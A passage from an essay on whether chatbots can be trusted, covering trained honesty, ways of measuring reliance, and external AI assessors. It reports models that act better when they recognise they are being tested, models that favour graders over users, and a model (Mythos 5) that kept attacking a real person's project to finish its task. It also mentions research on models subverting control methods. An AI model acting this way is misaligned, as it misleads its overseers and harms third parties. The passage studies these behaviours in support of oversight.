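### Is a trained disposition the chatbot's own?

Suppose these measures worked, and a chatbot's makers trained it to be reliably honest. One might object that the honesty belongs to the makers, because the chatbot has no more committed itself to telling the truth than a thermostat has to keeping the house warm.

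It isn't enough to object that the disposition came from training. Suppose Ruth is honest largely because her parents praised her for telling the truth and were upset when she lied. She didn't choose this upbringing and was too young to assess it. We would still call the honesty hers, and we would trust her less if she had had no such training.

Dorsch and Deroy offer a better version of the objection, based on the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between following a rule and accepting a norm. The planet Jupiter follows the laws of physics, while a child may decide not to steal because stealing is wrong. Animals are somewhere in between. When two dogs meet, their emotions move them to perform an elaborate ritual that they never decided on. In Gibbard's view, a rule becomes a norm for someone only if they feel moved to follow it or understand it as a norm. Dorsch and Deroy think AI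 does neither, which makes it more like Jupiter than like the dogs or the child.

Today's language models don't fit this comparison well. A chatbot can misapply a norm of honesty, discuss an exception to it, or behave differently after someone points out a mistake, while Jupiter can do none of this with the law of gravity. People dispute whether a chatbot understands the norm, but it has much of the ability that Gibbard associates with language and concepts. Dorsch and Deroy were also writing about tools like the one that scores calls to child welfare services, and they allow that future systems may be different.

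The half of Gibbard's account that concerns motivation is harder for a chatbot to satisfy. When asked, Mythos 5 could usually say that attacking a real person's project was out of bounds, but it continued the attack when it had a task to finish. It was not, in Gibbard's phrase, "in the grip" of the norm. People also fail this way, so one failure doesn't show that a model has no norms of its own. But if a model mentions honesty only when someone raises the subject, at best it knows the norm but isn't motivated by it.

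Dorsch and Deroy also argue that emotion requires a body whose chemistry needs constant regulation, which would rule out emotion in any chatbot. It isn't clear why being moved by a norm should depend on metabolism. If a model told the truth when lying would earn it a better score, and did so in situations unlike those in its training, it would be acting like someone committed to honesty, whether or not it felt anything.

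Designing a chatbot differs more clearly from raising a child in how much control the makers keep. Parents lose their power to influence a child's character after some years, and the grown child can examine what they taught and keep or reject it. A chatbot's makers can rewrite its character whenever they like, and for now they have good reason to keep this power. According to Mowshowitz, the Model Spec requires GPT to support attempts to correct it or shut it down. A model that resisted all changes to its values would be more firmly committed to them in one sense, but nobody could correct them if training had given it the wrong ones.

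A chatbot's honesty can therefore be its own in the way a person's temperament is, as a stable trait that explains its behavior. It is harder to see that honesty as a commitment to Ruth, because the chatbot can't guarantee it will still be honest after the next update. Only the company that makes it can promise her that, and so far companies have mainly promised to try to keep their chatbots honest.

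## How could anyone tell whether a chatbot is trustworthy?

Companies mostly promise only to try to make their chatbots honest, so someone has to check whether they succeeded. Ruth can check some answers against the leaflet in the packet or with the pharmacist. Experts can run thousands of tests, and a few can see how a company trains its models. But Ruth has to decide tonight whether to follow one piece of advice, and the experts' findings are about the model in general.

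### Counting good and bad reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers need to know whether each piece of advice was right and whether the person followed it. Suppose Ruth gets 100 answers about trains, bills and medicines, and someone later checks them all.

| | Ruth accepts | Ruth rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
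| Right advice | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong advice | 8 | 12 | 20 |

Ruth relied appropriately in 72 cases, accepting 60 right answers and rejecting 12 wrong ones. She accepted 8 of the 20 wrong answers, so her rate of overreliance is 40%. She rejected 20 of the 80 right ones, so her rate of underreliance is 25%.

If Ruth had accepted everything, she would have relied appropriately in 80 cases instead of 72, but she would also have accepted all 20 wrong answers. It is therefore better to report the two rates separately and consider how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, Ruth's mistakes did 8 × 10 + 20 = 100 units of harm, whereas accepting everything would have done 20 × 10 = 200.

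Nobody could fill in such a table for the advice about Anna.

### How often people question an answer

Records of real conversations can show whether people question what a chatbot tells them, but not whether their doubts are justified. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examines 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. Most came from conversations people had shared publicly, and the rest came from ChatGPT users who had agreed to be studied.

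In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model sorted these replies by whether the user asked for support ("What is your source?"), disputed the answer, or carried on. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these replies.

The other 71% weren't necessarily gullible. Some may have looked the answer up elsewhere, which the records don't show. Carrying on was also appropriate if the answer was right. The figures exclude people who left without replying.

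Much of the questioning came from a minority of conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned about 70% of the answers or more. These sceptical conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14%) than writing help (5.2%). Perhaps that is because people can tell the advice was wrong when a program crashes, but may not notice when an email is bad.

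Biswas and Lin also found that about 32% of answers invoked an authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The software that detected these appeals made mistakes, and a rough correction lowers the 32% to about 21%, which is still 16 times the share with an address. Some links may also be missing from the records. Even so, answers that invoked an authority often gave users nothing to look up.

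When an answer expressed uncertainty, the probability that users would ask for support, relative to carrying on, was only about 10% higher. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show what would happen if a chatbot stated its confidence more clearly. But it suggests that designers shouldn't assume people will check an answer just because the chatbot sounds unsure.

### Signs of relying too much

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a chatbot's answers, which let them tell when people relied on wrong ones. They recruited 77 people at two universities to rank items for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarise a scientific article, and plan a trip to Copenhagen. They instructed the chatbot, which was built on GPT-4, to include mistakes, such as false admission prices, and to defend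 them if anyone objected.

For the summary and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance by counting the planted errors that ended up in people's work. For the ranking, they compared how well people did with and without the chatbot. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling and pasting, and software grouped similar 10- to 60-second stretches of this activity.

Five patterns of behaviour were linked to overreliance. In the trip-planning task, people who relied too much on the chatbot pasted text five or six times a minute, often in whole paragraphs. More careful people pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result. Careful people also tended to read the task before using the chatbot, and to correct particular words in a summary rather than move whole blocks of text. When ranking items, they read the chatbot's answer and then worked alone, while others consulted it again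 for every item.

The fifth pattern is the most worrying, because it involved people who had doubts. They paused for a long time, asked the chatbot something like "But there is no air on the moon?", and then accepted its answer. One participant described explaining a disagreement to the chatbot, "and it convinced me". In the conversations Biswas and Lin studied, many of the users who questioned an answer also asked the same chatbot that had given it. If Ruth doubts an answer about ibuprofen, she needs to check the leaflet or ask the pharmacist.

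These patterns can't yet be used to detect overreliance in a particular person. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data for that, and the fifteen-minute limit on each task may have made careful people hurry. Their scores are also a poor measure of underreliance. Someone who ignored the chatbot completely would have kept none of its errors, but might have rejected a lot of good advice.

### Why explanations and citations can mislead

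Biswas and Lin cite experiments in which explanations made people rely on AI more without improving their decisions, and others in which citations raised trust even when the sources gave weak support.

An explanation can help Ruth tell right answers from wrong ones only if explanations of wrong answers tend to look worse, but language models can often explain both equally fluently. In the moon task, for example, the chatbot ranked matches highly and said they were crucial because oxygen was limited. Anyone who remembers that fire needs oxygen can spot the mistake, but someone who doesn't may find the explanation reassuring.

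Suppose that after the chatbot starts explaining its answers, Ruth accepts 64 of the 80 right ones and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. She now accepts 76 answers instead of 68, so she seems to trust the chatbot more. But she still relies on it appropriately in 72 cases, accepting 64 right answers and rejecting 8 wrong ones. She has also become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, since she now accepts 80% of the right answers, up from 75%, and 60% of the wrong ones, up from 40%.

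Citations can do better if people open them. A link to the right paragraph of the ibuprofen leaflet would let Ruth check the answer in a minute. If the chatbot lists twelve medical papers instead, she will probably be impressed by the number and read none of them. Designers should therefore test citations on both right and wrong answers, not just ask users whether they trust the chatbot more.

### What experts can learn

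Behavioural tests show what a model does in the situations the testers chose. They are good at finding faults, since one clear failure proves that the model can fail that way, but a clean record proves less. If a model fails with probability p in each independent test, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. With 300 tests and a failure rate of 1%, this is about 5%. So 300 clean tests are good evidence that the rate is below about 1%, but only if the tests resemble what users do. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean a thousand failures in every million conversations.

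Examining a model's internal workings can reveal information that its answers don't. For instance, researchers might find that when a chatbot agrees with Ruth that ibuprofen is safe, its internal activity resembles its activity for statements it treats as false. That would suggest the chatbot is flattering her rather than making a mistake. But researchers have to interpret this activity, and they may have found a pattern that merely tends to accompany falsehood. Finding no sign of deception is also weak evidence of honesty, because researchers may not know where to look.

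Records of real conversations cover the messy situations that testers don't think of, and can reveal rare faults. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations, 300 tests will almost certainly miss it, while a million records should contain about ten cases, though someone still has to find them. The records rarely show what happened next, so an assessor reading Ruth's conversation wouldn't learn that the sisters had stopped speaking. To search the records, assessors or their software must also read what people told the chatbot in confidence.

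### When a model recognises a test

A model, like the newer Claude models described earlier, may detect signs that it is being tested, such as an oddly tidy story or a file with an implausible name. If it then behaves better than it would with users, the results will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

Suppose a chatbot flatters users in 2% of the conversations it classifies as tests and 30% of all others. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see flattery in 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8% of tests. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, users will see flattery in 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 30% = 28.6% of real conversations. Running more tests of the same kind would make the testers more confident in the 4.8% figure without bringing it closer to the real rate.

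A model may answer more carefully when tested simply because it has learned that questions that look like exam questions call for careful answers, without plotting anything. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI which showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. That work also found that, as training by reward continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for.

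Testers can make tests more realistic by basing them on real conversations, including typing errors and months of saved notes. They can also check whether the chatbot behaves worse when it doesn't mention being tested, though it may recognise a test without saying so. The best check is probably to compare test results with records of real use. If a chatbot flatters people in 5% of tests and in 5% of similar real conversations, it matters less whether it recognised the tests.

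Ruth would benefit from a model that always behaved well because it suspected every conversation was a test, but it might behave differently once it had reason to think nobody was watching.

### Letting outsiders in

Companies do most of this testing themselves, and they have a stake in the results. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that it isn't enough for outsiders to test the finished model shortly before release. Serious problems can arise while a company is using a model internally, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as on the model. Models can also recognise tests, which is another reason not to rely on test results alone.

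In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. The company therefore lets evaluators see this information and publish their conclusions. The update also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

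The METR team has six members. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Redactions can remove important evidence from a public report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers know this because METR had kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report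 (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the methods meant to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

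Critics said this fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage someone who wants to report a problem. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

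By December, Apollo itself was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The limits might prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users, or whether the safeguards would catch them if they did. Apollo can say so publicly because its agreement lets it explain the conditions of its work. This makes its eventual report more useful, because if Apollo finds no problems, readers will know whether limits on its access kept it from looking everywhere.

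### When is belief in a chatbot's trustworthiness justified?

*Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Ferrario, 2024) distinguishes a system's actual and perceived trustworthiness. Actual trustworthiness depends on how far the system has the properties its use requires, such as accuracy and fairness. Designers can only estimate it, and it changes over time, for instance when doctors start prescribing drugs that didn't exist when the designers tested the system. Perceived trustworthiness is a user's degree of confidence, from 0 to 1, that the system is trustworthy.

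Ferrario calls trust and trustworthiness calibrated when the user's confidence that the system meets its standard equals the objective probability that it does. Suppose a company installs 1,000 copies of a diagnostic program in different hospitals, and each has a 70% chance of still meeting the standard a year later. A doctor's trust is calibrated if she is 70% confident that her hospital's copy will still meet the standard after that year.

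She might have picked that number at random, though, so calibration alone doesn't make her confidence justified. In Ferrario's account, it is justified only if it results from a reliable way of assessing the system. An assessment process is reliable if it tends to produce levels of confidence close to the true probabilities:

|confidence − probability| ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest error we will accept. If it is 0.1, a confidence of 0.9 is close enough to a probability of 0.8 but not to one of 0.6. Ruth's confidence in her chatbot isn't justified, because it comes mostly from months of the chatbot's sympathy, which a flatterer would also have given her.

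The account is harder to apply to a chatbot than to the hospital program. Copies of the program in different hospitals can fail separately, but millions of people may use the same chatbot, and one bad update can affect them all. The relevant probability is perhaps how often releases like this one meet the standard, but companies haven't made enough comparable releases to give a good estimate. In Ferrario's account, designers also set the standard. If they left out fairness to people like Anna, a user could judge accurately how likely the chatbot is to meet the standard without knowing whether it treats those people fairly.

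### Placing trust intelligently

On Ferrario's account, Ruth could be justified without knowing that her way of assessing the chatbot was reliable. Onora O'Neill asks for evidence that Ruth can use. Since her 2002 Reith Lectures, O'Neill has argued that we should try to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the rest. She doesn't think we should simply aim for more trust, because it is foolish to trust people who don't deserve it. To tell who does, we need evidence we can assess about whether someone is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. Publishing more information doesn't help if the people who need it can't follow it.

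In one talk, O'Neill gave the example of a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. The shop makes itself vulnerable to its customers, which gives them an easily understood reason to trust it. A chatbot company might similarly offer to compensate people for certain kinds of bad advice, and Ruth would learn more from that offer than from a hundred pages of test results.

Ruth can't assess a chatbot's training, but that needn't rule out trusting it by O'Neill's standard. She can't assess a drug trial either, and it would be strange to call her unintelligent for trusting a medicine that a regulator has approved. She can ask simpler questions about the chatbot's assessors: who pays them, whether the company can suppress their findings, and whether they have ever published something the company would rather have kept quiet. Ferrario also expects users to rely on certification by outsiders,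 since they can't run thousands of tests themselves.

Ruth now has to decide whether to trust METR, but that is easier than the original problem. She doesn't need to understand machine learning to see why it matters if there is a statement that a company removed most of the best evidence, or a complaint by rival researchers that assessors can't speak freely to staff. Her trust in assessors would be less reasonable if companies invited back only the lenient ones, or if all the assessors depended on the same few companies for access.

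A layperson can rely on assessors if they have examined what she wants to know, but so far they mostly haven't. METR's work at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI concern risks from powerful models inside the companies, and a good result wouldn't show that a chatbot gives fair advice about someone's sister. Transluce's review of tests for deception and manipulation is closer to what she wants to know. Academic studies of flattery are closer still, but the company may have replaced the models they tested by the time she hears about the results.

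### Is it still trust if someone is always checking?

If Ruth looks up every answer and assessors search the logs, perhaps they are only supervising the chatbot, as a manager supervises a careless trainee, rather than trusting it. This objection draws on the idea, discussed earlier, that close monitoring crowds out trust. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) also uses an account of "trust as anti-monitoring" to relate the justification of an AI system's trustworthiness to the need to monitor it in use.

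People often check a source so that they can eventually stop checking it. If Ruth compares the chatbot's answers about medicines with the leaflets for a few months and finds no errors, she has a reason to check less often. She might then look up one answer in ten, or 10 out of every 100. Those 10 checks would give her a 97% chance of catching at least one error if the chatbot were wrong 30% of the time (1 − 0.7^10), but only a 65% chance if it were wrong 10% of the time. Occasional checks are therefore much better at exposing a bad chatbot than a mediocre one.

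Someone else can also do the checking. Ruth can trust her father's tablets, in Nguyen's sense, while the drug regulator supervises them. Assessors could check chatbots in the same way. They don't have to trust a chatbot themselves, and would probably do their job worse if they did.

This reply works for ibuprofen, where checks have clear results. It is weaker for the advice about Anna, which Ruth can't check in the same way. It also depends on the company not having replaced the model since she last checked it. If the company has, she won't know to start checking again unless someone tells her.
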